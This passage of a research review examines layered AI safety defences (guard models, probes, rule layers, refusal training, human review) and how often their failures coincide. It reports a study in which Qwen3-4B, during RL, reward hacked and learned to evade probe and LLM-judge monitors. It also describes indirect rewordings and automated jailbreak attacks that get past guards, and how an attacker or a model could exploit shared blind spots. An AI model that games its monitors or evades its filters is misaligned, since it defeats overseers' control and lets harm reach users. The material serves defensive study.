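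It is less clear that the three versions differ only in bluntness. Karne allowed the indirect version to use a hypothetical, a fictional frame, a third party or a pretext, some of which other researchers would call jailbreaks. The indirect version was also typically the longest. The human checkers mostly agreed on which version was the least explicit, but they put all three in the intended order only 38% and 33% of the time, compared with 17% by guessing. The contrast between indirect and blunt is therefore more reliable than that between direct and blunt.

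A request counted as answered if any of eight responses complied. This fits the case of an attacker who keeps trying, but it makes the model's miss rate and the joint miss rates calculated above higher than they would be for a single attempt.

The main pattern held for a second model, Qwen3-32B, which answered 482, 114 and 27 requests in the three wordings. The best guard let through 195 of Qwen's 470 flipped requests. However, all the requests were single messages in English, and Karne turned off Gemma's written reasoning. The rewriting model refused 29 requests, mostly about biology, so the study provides little evidence about some of the harms that developers worry about most. None of the filters read the model's answers. An output filter might do better, because a harmful answer often has to spell out what the request only implied.

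### Training a guard to look past the wording

If a filter's verdict depends on how bluntly a request is worded, training it on more examples could remove that dependence. Karne trained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the 647 requests and tested it on the other 197. Before this training, Qwen3Guard caught 24% of the test requests that Gemma answered when they were worded indirectly. Training on the 450 requests in their original wording raised this to 42%. Training on all three wordings of each request, labelled unsafe, raised it to 98%.

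But this guard also flagged 16% of harmless requests that Karne had reworded indirectly, compared with 0.6% before training. All the indirect requests that the rewriter contributed to its training data were harmful, so the guard had replaced its earlier shortcut with a new one, treating indirectness as a sign of harm.

Karne fixed this by also writing the harmless training examples in three wordings. Indirect phrasing then appeared under both labels, so it no longer helped the guard tell harmful requests from harmless ones. The guard flagged only 1.1% of the indirect harmless requests and still caught 89% of the indirect requests Gemma answered. The gap in the guard's internal harm reading between requests Gemma answered and those it refused fell from 0.72 to 0.12 standard deviations.

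Under the theory of difficulty, a developer can weaken a common cause of failure by correcting only the filter. Gemma would still answer the same indirect requests, but they would no longer be unusually hard for the filter.

The trained guard wrongly flagged more harmless requests that contain a word suggesting violence or crime. On XSTest, a public set of such requests, its false alarm rate rose from 0.4% to 9.4%. The usual remedy is to add hard negatives, safe examples that resemble harmful ones. Karne added 1,350 from OR-Bench, a collection of harmless requests that models tend to refuse.

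Adding the hard negatives barely helped on XSTest, where false alarms fell only to 8.3%, and it seriously weakened the guard elsewhere. Karne tested the guards on 24 sets of harmful requests that none of them had trained on. Two-sided training had raised average recall on these from 44% to 55%, and the hard negatives brought it back to 44%. On requests that used persuasion, recall fell from 36% to under 4%. The guard still caught 91% of the indirect requests that Gemma answered in Karne's own test, so a developer who ran only that test would have missed the decline.

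The hard negatives backfired because they approach a harmful subject indirectly but are labeled "safe". Persuasive requests and jailbreaks are often worded the same way, so the guard learned to flag that style less often. When Karne added the same hard negatives to training data that had only the original wordings, with no indirect harmful examples to counter them, the guard's recall on the indirect requests that Gemma answered fell from 42% to 4%.

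Using harmless requests that contained the suspicious words, and writing each of them in three wordings too, worked better. Karne also penalised the guard for changing its original scores on harmless examples. Together these changes cut false alarms on XSTest to 4.8%, while recall on the indirect requests that Gemma answered stayed at 88%. But recall on persuasive requests fell from 36% to 23%. The same method raised Llama Guard 3's recall on those indirect requests from 5% to 90%, but its false alarm rate on XSTest was still 13%.

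## Attackers, training and layers that affect each other

Karne fixed every request before testing began, and nobody reworded one after a filter blocked it. People who attack a deployed system do reword their requests. An adaptive attacker knows what the defences are and searches for prompts that will get past them.

### What an attacker needs

A joint miss rate is an average over many requests, but an attacker needs only one request to get past every layer. Suppose two layers each miss 1% of harmful requests, independently, so that one request in 10,000 gets past both. That rate is good against ordinary misuse, but someone who tries 10,000 rewordings of one request, each with the same small chance of success, has a 63% chance of getting at least one through ($1 - 0.9999^{10{,}000}$). An attacker who learns from failed attempts needs far fewer tries.

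A low correlation between the layers' misses on test requests doesn't rule out a shared failure, because attackers write requests that the test didn't contain. Two layers might share no misses on 1,000 test requests and still both miss a prompt that someone writes the following week. Layers that work differently may make such a prompt harder to find, since it has to get past all of them, but a developer can only learn how much harder by attacking the layers together.

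When several layers share a weakness, an attacker who finds a prompt that exploits it can get past all of them with the effort of beating one. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026), a study that uses a safety judge's scores to train models to refuse, reports that such judges share a blind spot and warns that this finding could help people evade them.

Performance on ordinary requests can be a poor guide to performance under attack. One defense that Alotaibi and Ahmed tested, a probe on a middle layer of Vicuna-7B, blocked 89 of 100 harmful requests in their original wording but none of the 300 prompts that an automated attack produced from them. The highest score among the attacked prompts was −10.5, well below the probe's threshold of −5.2.

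### Seven layers and two attacks

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven layers around Vicuna-7B and repeated most of the study on Llama 2 7B. Both models are small and date from 2023. The 100 harmful requests came from JailbreakBench, a public test set.

The experiments used two automated attacks. The recombining attack puts stock sentences in front of a request and keeps the combinations that work best. The rewriting attack uses a second language model, which reads each reply and rewrites the prompt. Both attacks were given information about the layer they targeted, and each was run three times against every layer separately. Other language models judged whether the answers were harmful. The table shows how often Vicuna gave a harmful answer.

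| Layer added | What it does | Original wording | Recombining attack | Rewriting attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 7% | 74% | 22% |
| Guard model | Labels requests and answers as safe or unsafe | 0% | 3% | 19% |
| Perturbation aggregator | Gives the model several altered copies of the prompt and follows the majority | 3% | 65% | 19% |
| Likelihood filter | Blocks text that is improbable according to the model | 7% | 72% | 24% |
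| Middle probe | Reads activations halfway through the model | 3% | 73% | 21% |
| Early probe | Reads activations nearer the start | 3% | 75% | 21% |
| Token-anomaly filter | Blocks unusual strings of tokens, using no learned model | 7% | 74% | 24% |
| Refusal prompt | Adds a standing instruction to refuse harmful requests | 3% | 75% | 7% |

A developer who tested only against the recombining attack would keep the guard model and might drop almost all the other layers. The guard cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, while five of the other six layers made no measurable difference.

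The rewriting attack changes that assessment. It tried a median of 24 candidate prompts per request, compared with 720 for the recombining attack, so it unsurprisingly did worse against the other layers. But it did better against the guard, getting through 19% of the time, which a smaller budget can't explain. Alotaibi and Ahmed say the guard recognises the stock sentences as a jailbreak attempt, whereas the rewriting model changes the request itself until it looks harmless. This resembles Karne's indirect wordings, which also got past text guards.

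Alotaibi and Ahmed add that the guard is still useful, because 81% of the rewriting attack's attempts against it failed. However, 78% also failed against Vicuna with no layer added. The comparison may be a little unfair to the guard, because the attacks on each layer started from prompts already optimised against the bare model and so involved more searching in total. Even so, the best layer against the rewriting attack was the refusal prompt, which had done nothing against the recombining attack.

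### Three questions about a stack

"Do these layers fail together?" can mean several things once an attacker is involved, and Alotaibi and Ahmed separate three of them.

- Are the same harmful behaviours reachable past each layer? Here the attacker may write a different prompt for each one.
- Do two layers miss the same prompt? Both have to receive identical text, as the joint-rate formula requires.
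- What gets past the assembled stack? The attacker faces all the layers at once.

They show that answering one of these questions doesn't answer the others. Excluding the guard, correlations between pairs of layers ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 on reachable behaviours, though two runs of the same attack on the bare model agreed about as closely.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested whether the layers miss the same prompts. They collected the recombining attack's 800 final prompts, 100 from each of the seven layers and 100 from the bare model, and gave all of them to every layer. The guard blocked 786, the middle probe 30 and the token-anomaly filter seven. The likelihood filter and the early probe blocked none.

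The likelihood filter and the early probe never fired, and their failures matched completely, with a phi of 1.00. Alotaibi and Ahmed count a failure only if the model also gives a harmful answer, so two filters that never fire both fail on exactly the requests that the model answers. In the earlier example, a filter that never fired had no correlation with other layers, because it missed every harmful request.

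A layer can also block many prompts while adding almost no protection. On Llama 2, the middle probe blocked 514 of the 800 prompts, but nearly all of them would have failed anyway, so it made very little difference to which requests received a harmful answer (its results had a correlation of 0.97 with those of the bare model). Recall on answered requests is meant to expose this problem, which also occurs under attack.

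Alotaibi and Ahmed first predicted the assembled stack's failures from separate tests, as a developer could, by counting the behaviours for which the separate attacks had succeeded against every layer. Then they attacked the layers together.

| Layers | Predicted from separate attacks | Measured on the assembled stack | Strongest layer alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| All seven, Vicuna | 2% | 2% | 3% |
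| Six without the guard, Vicuna | 47% | 57% | 65% |
| Six without the guard, Llama 2 | 1% | 6% | 5% |

Alotaibi and Ahmed also tested the stack without the guard, because too few attacks succeeded with it for a useful comparison. On Vicuna, the six remaining layers let through 57% of attacks, compared with the 47% predicted from separate measurements of the layers. A developer relying on that prediction would have expected the stack to improve on the strongest single layer by about 17 percentage points, but the actual improvement was about seven. The researchers also attacked four pairs of layers on Vicuna, and no pair did better than its stronger layer alone.

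They attribute the gap between prediction and measurement to interactions between layers, but some of it probably comes from luck in the attack. The recombining attack succeeds on 74% of behaviours against bare Vicuna, though the behaviours it succeeds on vary between runs. From their figures, two separate runs would both succeed on only about 67%, even with no layer added. The likelihood and token-anomaly filters block little, and the measured success rate against both together was 72%, close to that of the bare model, but the prediction was 65%. Requiring several separate attacks all to succeed therefore makes the prediction too low even if the layers don't affect each other. Whatever the cause of the gap, a developer who relies on the prediction will be too optimistic about the combined defence.

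Multiplying the six success rates gives an even worse estimate, 14%, because each rate already includes the model's own refusals and multiplying counts them six times.

Alotaibi and Ahmed cite work by McKenzie and colleagues (2026), who defeated a pipeline of safeguards by breaking its stages in sequence. Luo (2026), however, tested 19 attacks against 15 defences in *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* and found that well-chosen combinations of defences gave substantial safety with little loss of usefulness. The two results are compatible because Luo's attacks were single messages from someone without access to the system's internals. A stack that holds up well against attackers with limited knowledge may do much worse against one who knows every layer.

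Alotaibi and Ahmed also used only single messages, one test set and two kinds of attack. They make no claim about the largest current models or commercial stacks, so their percentages shouldn't be applied to either.

### When one layer alters what another reads

So far the attacker has been the one adapting. The layers can also change each other, and the clearest demonstration concerns false alarms.

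The stack that Alotaibi and Ahmed built around Vicuna refused 83 of 100 harmless requests written as counterparts to the harmful ones, compared with the 60 predicted from testing each layer separately. The 83 included 23 that no layer refused when tested alone.

The two layers mainly responsible are the refusal prompt, which adds text to what the model reads, and the aggregator, which replaces the user's prompt with altered copies. Together they cause refusals that neither causes alone. The stack refused 398 of 400 harmless requests from OR-Bench (99.5%), compared with about 90% predicted from the separate tests. Both sets contain requests that resemble harmful ones, so a stack would refuse fewer ordinary requests, but the experiment does show that the layers interact. Because of this interaction, the order of the layers also matters, and Alotaibi and Ahmed treat the same seven components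 in a different sequence as a different system.

An added layer could conceivably weaken the model's refusals too. On Llama 2, the recombining attack succeeded 50% of the time when the model was behind the aggregator and 15% of the time against the bare model. Most of the gap came from the prompts, since the search against the aggregator happened to find stronger ones. When Alotaibi and Ahmed gave the same 100 prompts from that search to the model with and without the aggregator, it answered 53 harmfully with the aggregator and 42 without, a difference small enough to be chance.

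There is a plausible mechanism, though. The aggregator relies on small changes to an attacker's prompt breaking the attack, so that most of the altered copies get a refusal. If the model's refusals are fragile, the changes may break the refusal instead. Most copies would then get an answer, and the aggregator would pass one of the answers on, so the external layer would undo the trained-in constraint. This is a hypothesis, because the experiment doesn't isolate the mechanism.

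### Training a model against its filter

The Qwen Team's experiment with Qwen3Guard, described earlier, rewarded a model for answers that the filter judged safe. Such a reward doesn't correct the model when the filter misses an unsafe answer, and it could even teach the model to produce more of these answers.

This has happened in training, though with reward hacking rather than refusal. A model reward hacks when it earns credit by exploiting a flaw in a task instead of doing the task. In *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, on programming problems with such a flaw and penalised it whenever a monitor, either a probe or an LLM judge, flagged an answer as cheating. Most of the training runs still ended with a model that cheated.

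The model evaded the probe in two stages. It first moved towards kinds of cheating that the probe already missed. Later its activations shifted, so that the probe scored cheating answers lower than it would have scored the same text before training. In runs monitored by the judge, cheating answers contained more reassurance, and 29% ended with an explanatory passage, compared with 5% in unmonitored runs. Such features were only weakly associated with the judge's mistakes, so they are unlikely to fully explain them.

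A monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked during training. Stronger or more frequent penalties suppressed cheating better but also taught the model to evade the monitor more. However, a probe trained on examples of cheating from the same task did keep cheating down, though in new runs the model's activations still shifted away from what the probe detected.

When a model is stacked with a filter, training may teach the model to behave in ways the filter misses. Wong and colleagues demonstrate this evasion for cheating on tasks. We infer from their result that a model trained to refuse would learn to evade a safety filter in the same way.

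Ball and Haupt (2025) reach a related conclusion by argument in *Don't Walk the Line*. Developers commonly fine-tune a model to make its safety filter less likely to block its answers. Ball and Haupt argue that this pushes answers to just below the filter's threshold, where they look safe enough to pass but the filter is least certain. Small errors in the score then determine whether an answer is blocked, so both misses and false alarms increase.

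They also give a short proof that the system's value is lowest for answers that score exactly at the filter's threshold. Let $t$ be the filter's score, with higher scores meaning less safe, and let $\tau$ be the threshold. Suppose that as $t$ rises, letting an answer through never becomes more valuable and blocking it never becomes less valuable, and that the developer has set $\tau$ where the two are equally valuable. The filter lets answers through below $\tau$ and blocks them above it, so moving away from $\tau$ in either direction never lowers the system's value.

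Ball and Haupt propose rewarding the model for usefulness plus $|t - 0.5|$, the distance from a threshold of 0.5. They tested this on four models with up to 14 billion parameters, using a version of Llama Guard as the filter. GPT-4.1 judged the combined system's output and gave lower average harmfulness scores for all four. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the score fell from 0.19 to 0.04 with no significant loss of helpfulness. The experiment compares the remedy with the original models, so it doesn't measure the harm that Ball and Haupt attribute to the usual method.

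The remedy's distance term gives the same reward to a plainly safe answer and to a plainly harmful one that the filter is sure to block. Ball and Haupt intend this, because they are optimising the whole system. But it makes the model depend on the filter. The term also gives that reward to a harmful answer that the filter confidently but wrongly scores as safe.

### Slips and selected cases

Suppose an agent could reach a forbidden goal in 20 ways, and a filter has an independent 10% chance of missing each one. If the agent takes one of them at random by mistake, the filter misses it 10% of the time. If the agent is pursuing the goal and can tell which actions the filter would block, it succeeds whenever the filter misses at least one of the 20, which has a probability of 88% ($1 - 0.9^{20}$).

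When a model fails by accident, the filter judges something like a random sample of cases, so its measured recall is a reasonable guide to how many it will catch. A model that chooses its actions with the filter in mind mostly produces cases the filter gets wrong, even though the filter and its average miss rate are the same.

Wong and colleagues provide some evidence that selection matters this much. They built artificial monitors by taking the correct verdicts on the model's answers and reversing a random share, so the errors had no pattern for the model to exploit. At 70% or 90% accuracy, these monitors matched or outperformed real probes and judges of equal or higher accuracy. At 90% accuracy, cheating earned an expected reward of 0.8 and an honest attempt earned about 1.25, so a cheating model could earn more only by cheating less. A real monitor's errors follow a pattern, and a model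 that finds it can cheat without being penalized.

In that experiment, training reinforced, over many steps, whatever the monitor missed. The claim that a deployed model might plan around its filter rests on argument rather than on this experiment, and it further assumes that the model has a forbidden aim and can predict what the filter will flag. Training against the filter would give the model information about what it flags. A model that had never received feedback from the filter would have to learn about it some other way, and might be caught if it guessed wrong.

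### When people rely on the other layer

Layers can also affect each other through the people who build and run them. The political scientist Scott Sagan made this case about guards at nuclear sites, when many people were calling for more of them after the attacks of September 2001. Sagan (2004) warns in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* that efforts to improve security can increase the risks they are meant to reduce. Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reprints long passages of the paper, which describe three ways this can happen.

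An extra component can make all the others fail. Sagan's example is an aircraft engine that sometimes fails by exploding or catching fire. He assumes that 40% of engine failures destroy the other engines too. If we also suppose that each engine has a 10% chance of failing, a plane with one engine loses all power 10% of the time, a plane with two does so 8.2% of the time, and a plane with three 11.5%. A plane with three engines is therefore more likely to lose all power than a plane with one. Sagan reports that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

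People may also do less because they expect someone else to do the work, which Sagan calls social shirking. He points out that redundant people and agencies know about each other, unlike redundant machine parts, which are "unaware of each other's existence". Norman (2004), in *With safety and security, more can be less*, gives the example of NASA's Genesis spacecraft. More than 100 people had reviewed it, but it crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down. Norman suspects that the number of reviewers was part of the problem.

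Finally, people may take more risks because they have a backup, which Sagan calls overcompensation. His main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*. The night before the launch in January 1986, engineers worried that cold weather would stop a rubber seal in the booster rocket from working. Four senior managers at the booster's manufacturer had supported a delay, but changed their minds when a NASA official reminded them that there was a second seal. The cold affected both seals. Sagan's reading is disputed, as other explanations of the decision stress pressure to launch or a culture that had come to accept abnormal risks.

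The evidence for these effects is mixed. *Thinking About How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, Bunn's reply to Sagan, cites interviews suggesting that tighter security after 2001 had counterproductive effects at some American nuclear plants. But Bunn adds that Sagan's argument doesn't rule out a substantial benefit from more guards. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated a simple security system as it gained guards, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses, common-mode error and social shirking. The third, overcompensation, didn't make the simulated system backfire, though such simulations depend heavily on their assumptions.

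Sagan's and Norman's cases come from aviation, spaceflight and security, so applying them to AI developers is an argument by analogy. The teams responsible for a model and its filter, rather than the systems themselves, might become less careful because the other layer exists. Suppose the model answers 10% of harmful requests and the filter independently misses 10%, so that 1% get past both. After complaints about needless refusals, the model team relaxes the model until it answers 30% of harmful requests, reasoning that the filter will catch most of them. The filter team, under pressure over false alarms, raises its threshold until the filter misses 20%, reasoning that the model refuses most harmful requests anyway. Now 6% get past both layers, six times as many as before, even though the layers' errors are still independent.

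Either decision could have been sensible by itself. A filter may be a good reason to train a model to refuse less, if the gain in usefulness outweighs the extra harm that gets through. The danger Sagan describes is that each team judges its change as if the other layer still provided as much protection as it used to.

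## What makes the errors differ

To keep a second layer from missing the same requests as the first, a developer can give it a different mechanism, different information, a different question to answer or different training data. The developer can also buy the layer from another vendor, keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, or add human review. A realistic aim is errors that are close to independent, because nobody has shown how to engineer negative covariance, which would be better still.

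### Fixed rules and language models

A rule layer misses a dangerous command when no one has written a pattern that matches it. A language model has no such list of patterns, and presumably misses commands for other reasons, such as misjudging their effects. Combining the two is promising because they may miss different commands.

Yang tested the idea in October 2026 on 1,119 agent actions, 560 of which should be blocked. The rule layer had 174 patterns. The four LLM judges were OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and three of Anthropic's Claude models. Yang hid the human-written description of each action from the judges because many descriptions of dangerous actions contained a word that revealed the answer.

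The rule layer missed 13.4% of the dangerous actions and Claude Opus missed 10.5%. If their errors were independent, 1.4% of the actions would get past both, and 1.3% did (7 of 560). Claude Haiku also missed 10.5%. If its errors were independent of Opus's, 1.1% of the actions would get past both models, but 5.2% did (29 of 560).

To compare stacks, Yang converts each joint miss rate into a number of multiplication-equivalent layers. This is the number of independent layers that would produce the same joint miss rate, if each had the stack's typical miss rate:

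$$n_{\text{mult}} = \frac{\ln P(\text{all miss})}{\ln g},$$

where $g$ is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates (for two layers, the square root of their product). Two independent layers score 2. Haiku and Opus score 1.32, because $0.105^{1.32}$ is about 5.2%. The rule layer and Opus score 2.06, slightly above 2, because they missed slightly fewer actions together than multiplication predicts.

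Two layers whose misses overlap completely score 1 if they have the same miss rate, but more than 1 if they don't. For example, if one layer misses 1% of actions and the other misses 10%, including all those the first misses, the pair scores 1.33 although the weaker layer adds nothing. Yang therefore reports the score that complete overlap would give, which is the minimum possible, beside each pair's actual score. For the pairs below, this minimum is at most 1.17 when referrals to a human count as misses.

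| Pair | Referral to a human counts as a miss | Referral counts as a catch |
|---|---|---|
| Rule layer and one judge | 1.86 to 2.09 | 1.80 to 2.13 |
| Two judges | 1.22 to 1.44 | 1.21 to 1.57 |

Yang later collected the Claude judges' verdicts again with fixed model versions. Some judges' miss rates changed a lot, but the pattern held. With referrals counted as misses, the values were 1.88 to 2.18 for the rule layer and a judge, and 1.20 to 1.37 for two judges.

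One reason for caution is that two of the three collections of actions helped shape the rules. The developers tuned the rules on one collection and added rules when actions in the other exposed gaps. When Yang reran the second collection with the rules as they stood before those additions, the scores barely changed. Another reason is that Yang's formal test failed to establish that the rule layer and the judges were independent.

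The advantage was smaller on 558 risky scripts from another research team. The rule layer missed 431 of these, and the judges missed between 336 and 407. The rule layer paired with a judge scored about halfway between complete overlap and independence, which was still better than two judges paired together. Much of the overlap tracked how hard the scripts were, so adding a different mechanism helps less if most cases are hard for every layer.

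Layers with different mechanisms can also fail together if they depend on the same model. Alotaibi, Ahmed and colleagues tested layers that worked in quite different ways, but the layers' failures were strongly correlated, partly because every layer's results included the protected model's own refusals. Yang's study, by contrast, doesn't measure the agent's own refusals, so we can only infer that a rule layer would complement a trained-in constraint as well as it complements a judge.

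### Judges from other vendors

A judge from another company may have learned from different examples and a different policy, but in Yang's study using one made little difference. With referrals counted as misses, two Claude judges together scored 1.22 to 1.32, and GPT-5.5 with a Claude judge scored 1.34 to 1.44. That small gain may come from how the older GPT-5.5 verdicts were collected, 90 actions at a time and with no record of the settings.

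Yang then tested a judge from a third company, DeepSeek, on 431 of the dangerous actions. It scored 1.26 to 1.34 when paired with each of the other judges and 1.83 with the rule layer. The GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek pair scored 1.26, no better than a typical pair of Claude judges. This agrees with Kim and colleagues' earlier finding that models from different developers share many of their errors.

Yang couldn't establish why the judges' errors overlap so much. Some actions are harder for every judge, which explains an estimated 32% to 62% of the overlap, depending on how Yang measured difficulty and counted referrals. Two judges missed disguised commands together less often than other commands, which is evidence against the idea that disguises fool all judges in the same way, though the numbers were small.

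### The request and the answer together

A filter can read text that didn't exist when the model began its answer, including the answer itself. Cunningham and colleagues measured what Anthropic gained by replacing separate input and output filters with an exchange filter. They paid red-teamers to look for high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning single strategies that each got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

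| System | Vulnerabilities found | Queries submitted | Rate per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output filters | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange filter | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |

The exchange filter cut the rate by slightly more than half. The older system also read both the request and the answer, so having more text doesn't fully explain the gain. The most obvious explanation is that some answers look harmless until one reads the request. But the exchange filter also used a larger model to read answers than the old output filter did, which made the system about 50% more expensive to run. The two systems also protected different Claude models, though Cunningham and colleagues doubt this mattered much.

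The difference could also be luck. If the two systems were equally strong, a split at least this favourable to the exchange filter would occur about a quarter of the time. However, a later system that also read both sides together had five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, nearly the same rate as the exchange filter, so luck is less likely to explain the whole difference.

These vulnerabilities are joint failures, because the red-teamers had to get past both the model and the filter. An exchange filter could have helped by missing fewer harmful exchanges in general or by having misses that overlapped less with the model's, and the counts don't separate these two effects.

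Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, and a filter could read that too. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested 18 text guards on requests, reasoning and answers, and 14 did worst on the reasoning. WildGuard's F1 score was 86 out of 100 on requests, 70 on answers and 60 on reasoning. Other language models supplied most of the correct labels, so these scores partly measure agreement with those models. Still, they suggest that extra information won't help much if the filter hasn't learned to read it.

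### The model's activations

A probe reads the protected model's activations, so it has information that no text filter has. Cunningham and colleagues trained a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with some of the same data that they used for two text filters, a version of Claude Haiku 4.5 and a model about a third of its size.

The researchers scored about 7,000 red-teaming exchanges with the probe and two text filters, one of them the Haiku filter. The two text filters ranked the exchanges more similarly than the probe and the Haiku filter did. Averaging the scores of the probe and the Haiku filter stopped substantially more attacks than using either alone, while averaging the scores of the two text filters brought only a modest gain. So layers can be less correlated even if they learn from the same examples.

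The weights for each average were chosen on the same exchanges used to measure the result. This usually makes a combination look better than it is, though equal weights did almost as well. The correlation also covers the full ranking of exchanges rather than just the misses, so we can't convert it into a joint miss rate.

A more important limitation is that the comparison is between a probe and a text filter. In a stack, the probe also has to catch what the protected model misses, using that same model's activations. Karne's probes were weak on indirect requests, as Gemma was, and caught only about a fifth of those that Gemma answered. Both results can be true, since a probe may complement a text filter and still make many of the same errors as the model. Anthropic's probe also had an advantage over Karne's because it kept reading activations as the model wrote its answer.

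### A different question

Refusal training teaches a model to judge whether a request is harmful. A filter could instead check for something simpler, such as whether the text is about biology. Its output would then be less likely to depend on how bluntly the user states a harmful aim.

Cunningham and colleagues describe OpenAI systems in which a small classifier checks the topic, and a second classifier that uses more compute examines only the text the first one passes on. The topic classifier can't block text by itself, because most questions about biology are harmless. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) shows a similar difficulty with probes that separated harmful requests from harmless ones well on broad test sets. When both kinds of request concerned the same topic, the probes blocked legitimate requests or missed harmful ones.

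Unlike the stacks discussed so far, this two-stage arrangement, called a cascade, lets harm through if either stage fails, because the expensive classifier checks only what the first one flags. If each stage independently misses 10% of harmful requests, the cascade misses 19%. It would miss only 10% if the two stages always failed together, so independence makes a cascade less safe. A developer therefore has to set the first stage to miss almost nothing and accept many false alarms from it. Cunningham and colleagues did this in their cascade, which passed about 10% of traffic to the second stage. The cascade costs less to run and wrongly blocks fewer users.

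A rule layer could check whether an action is permitted instead of whether it is harmful. If an agent has no permission to delete a database, a permission check blocks the deletion however persuasive the reason for it. Such a check can't stop harm that an agent does with permitted actions. Yang lists several published designs based on permissions but found no measurements of how their errors relate to those of other layers. Yang's own rules only matched patterns in text, so the case for permission checks rests mainly on argument.

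### Different training examples

A developer can change which requests a filter misses without changing the filter's design or base model. After Karne trained Qwen3Guard on harmful and harmless requests, each worded three ways, the filter's recall on indirect requests that Gemma answered rose from 24% to 89%.

New examples don't always help the stack, even if they improve the filter. The cloud rules that Yang added made the rule layer more accurate but didn't catch any more of the dangerous actions that all the judges missed. Most of the improvement came on an unfamiliar collection, where the original rules had missed 52.9% of dangerous actions. All four judges had already caught every dangerous action that the new rules stopped there. The rule layer's remaining misses therefore overlapped more with the judges' misses, and its scores for multiplication-equivalent layers fell.

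Karne's training examples covered a kind of request that the protected model was known to answer, while the cloud rules covered a topic. A developer who wants to improve the stack should probably choose new examples from the cases its other layers miss, rather than those the new layer misses.

### Knowledge the model never had

Refusals and filters both depend on recognising harm in a request or an answer. A model that never learned how to do something dangerous can't explain it from memory, even if every other layer fails. Developers can try to keep a model from learning such things by removing dangerous material from its training text.

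*Deep Ignorance* tested this with models of 6.9 billion parameters, trained from scratch. The strictest filtering removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list about dangerous biology, or about 8% of the main training text. The resulting models did no better than guessing on one of two formats of questions about the removed subject, and their general knowledge didn't measurably suffer. The models also didn't regain the knowledge during 10,000 steps of further training on texts related to biological threats, whereas earlier protections had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

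This matters most for models that anyone can download. A user who runs such a model can leave out the external filter, so the developer has to rely on what is in the model itself.

But the models with filtered training data could still use dangerous information if a prompt contained it. In the study, they did well on 1,000 biology questions that each came with a passage containing the answer. An agent that can search the web could find such passages itself. The risk may be limited, because a person could use the same search tool without the model.

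The study also tested circuit breaking, a later round of training that disrupts the model's internal processing of dangerous material. The two protections had different weaknesses.

| Test | Filtered training data | Circuit breaking |
|---|---|---|
| Questions from memory | Mostly held | Mostly held |
| Questions with the answer in the prompt | Failed | Held |
| Further training on unrelated text | Held | Soon failed |

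This is good evidence that two protections can fail under different conditions, and models with both did better on several tests than models with only one. However, no combination of protections worked when the researchers both trained the model further and put answers in the prompt. Each protection made up for the other's failures only when the researchers tested one condition at a time.

Filtering the training data can also fail for the same reason as the refusals and the external filter, if the developer uses the same policy for all three. Data filtering suits harms that require specialised knowledge. It would do much less about harassment or fraud, because a model needs no rare facts to write a threatening message. The study measured knowledge of biology with multiple-choice questions. It didn't measure the ability to cause harm, or how often a request succeeds despite both the missing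 knowledge and an external filter.

### Human review

A person can look up who the user is, ask what a command is for, or wait for more information, so there is good reason to expect a person's errors to differ from a model's. But people also find some cases harder than others, and these may be the same cases that are hard for a model.

In Yang's results, the share of dangerous actions missed can depend heavily on a human reviewer. GPT-5.5 let 8 of the 560 dangerous actions through and referred another 47 to a human. Together, GPT-5.5 and the reviewer would miss 1.4% of dangerous actions if the reviewer stopped all 47, and 9.8% if the reviewer approved them all. Yang had no human reviewers in the study, so the true miss rate could be anywhere between the two.

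A reviewer who sees only what a filter refers may greatly reduce false alarms by settling doubtful cases, but can't catch anything the filter lets through. To catch any of those misses, the reviewer would also have to check a sample of the actions the filter approved. That takes time, and Yang cites work on how limited capacity and fatigue affect human oversight.

### Independence and competence

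A second layer has to be reasonably accurate as well as different. If we divide the joint miss rate by the first layer's miss rate, $p_1$, we get the share of the first layer's misses that the second also misses:

$$P(\text{second misses} \mid \text{first misses}) = p_2 + \phi\sqrt{\frac{(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}{p_1}}.$$

The first term, $p_2$, is the second layer's own miss rate, which measures its competence. The other term is what the overlap between the layers' errors adds, and it is zero if the errors are independent. The first two rows below use Yang's results, with referrals counted as catches. The third row shows a hypothetical layer with independent errors and the same miss rate as the rule layer had on the unfamiliar collection.

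| Layer added to Claude Opus | Its own miss rate | Added by overlap | Share of Opus's misses it also misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 10.5% | 38.6 points | 49.2% |
| Rule layer | 13.4% | −1.5 points | 11.9% |
| Independent but inaccurate layer | 52.9% | 0 points | 52.9% |

Haiku is accurate and catches about half of what Opus misses, even though their errors overlap heavily. The inaccurate layer catches slightly less, although its errors overlap with Opus's no more than chance would predict. The number of multiplication-equivalent layers can't be used to see this difference, because it adjusts for each layer's miss rate.

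The same problem appeared in Yang's direct comparisons. On the largest collection, where the rule layer missed only 6.1% of dangerous actions, stacks that paired the rule layer with a judge did significantly better than stacks of two judges in all twelve comparisons. On the unfamiliar collection, the stacks with the rule layer did better in only one of twelve.

Independence and competence can also conflict, according to Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*. They built 38 readings of harm from the activations of 15 models, including versions of Latent Guard, and tested them on 2,248 reworded requests. To test whether a reading followed the model's own decision, they compared pairs of models on requests that one refused and the other answered. A reading that depended only on the request couldn't follow both models'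 decisions, and would score zero on their measure. The model's own probability of beginning its reply with a refusal scored about 0.49.

The models refused 32% of the harmful requests. Mishra and colleagues set each reading to flag as many harmless requests as the model had refused. Latent Guard then caught 23% of the harmful requests when it read the activations at the end of the request, where readings were only weakly tied to the model's decision. It caught 44% when it read them just before the reply, but its tie to the decision there measured 0.42, so it was mostly detecting the decision to refuse. None of the 38 readings was both nearly independent of the model's decision and clearly better than the model's refusals at catching harmful requests.

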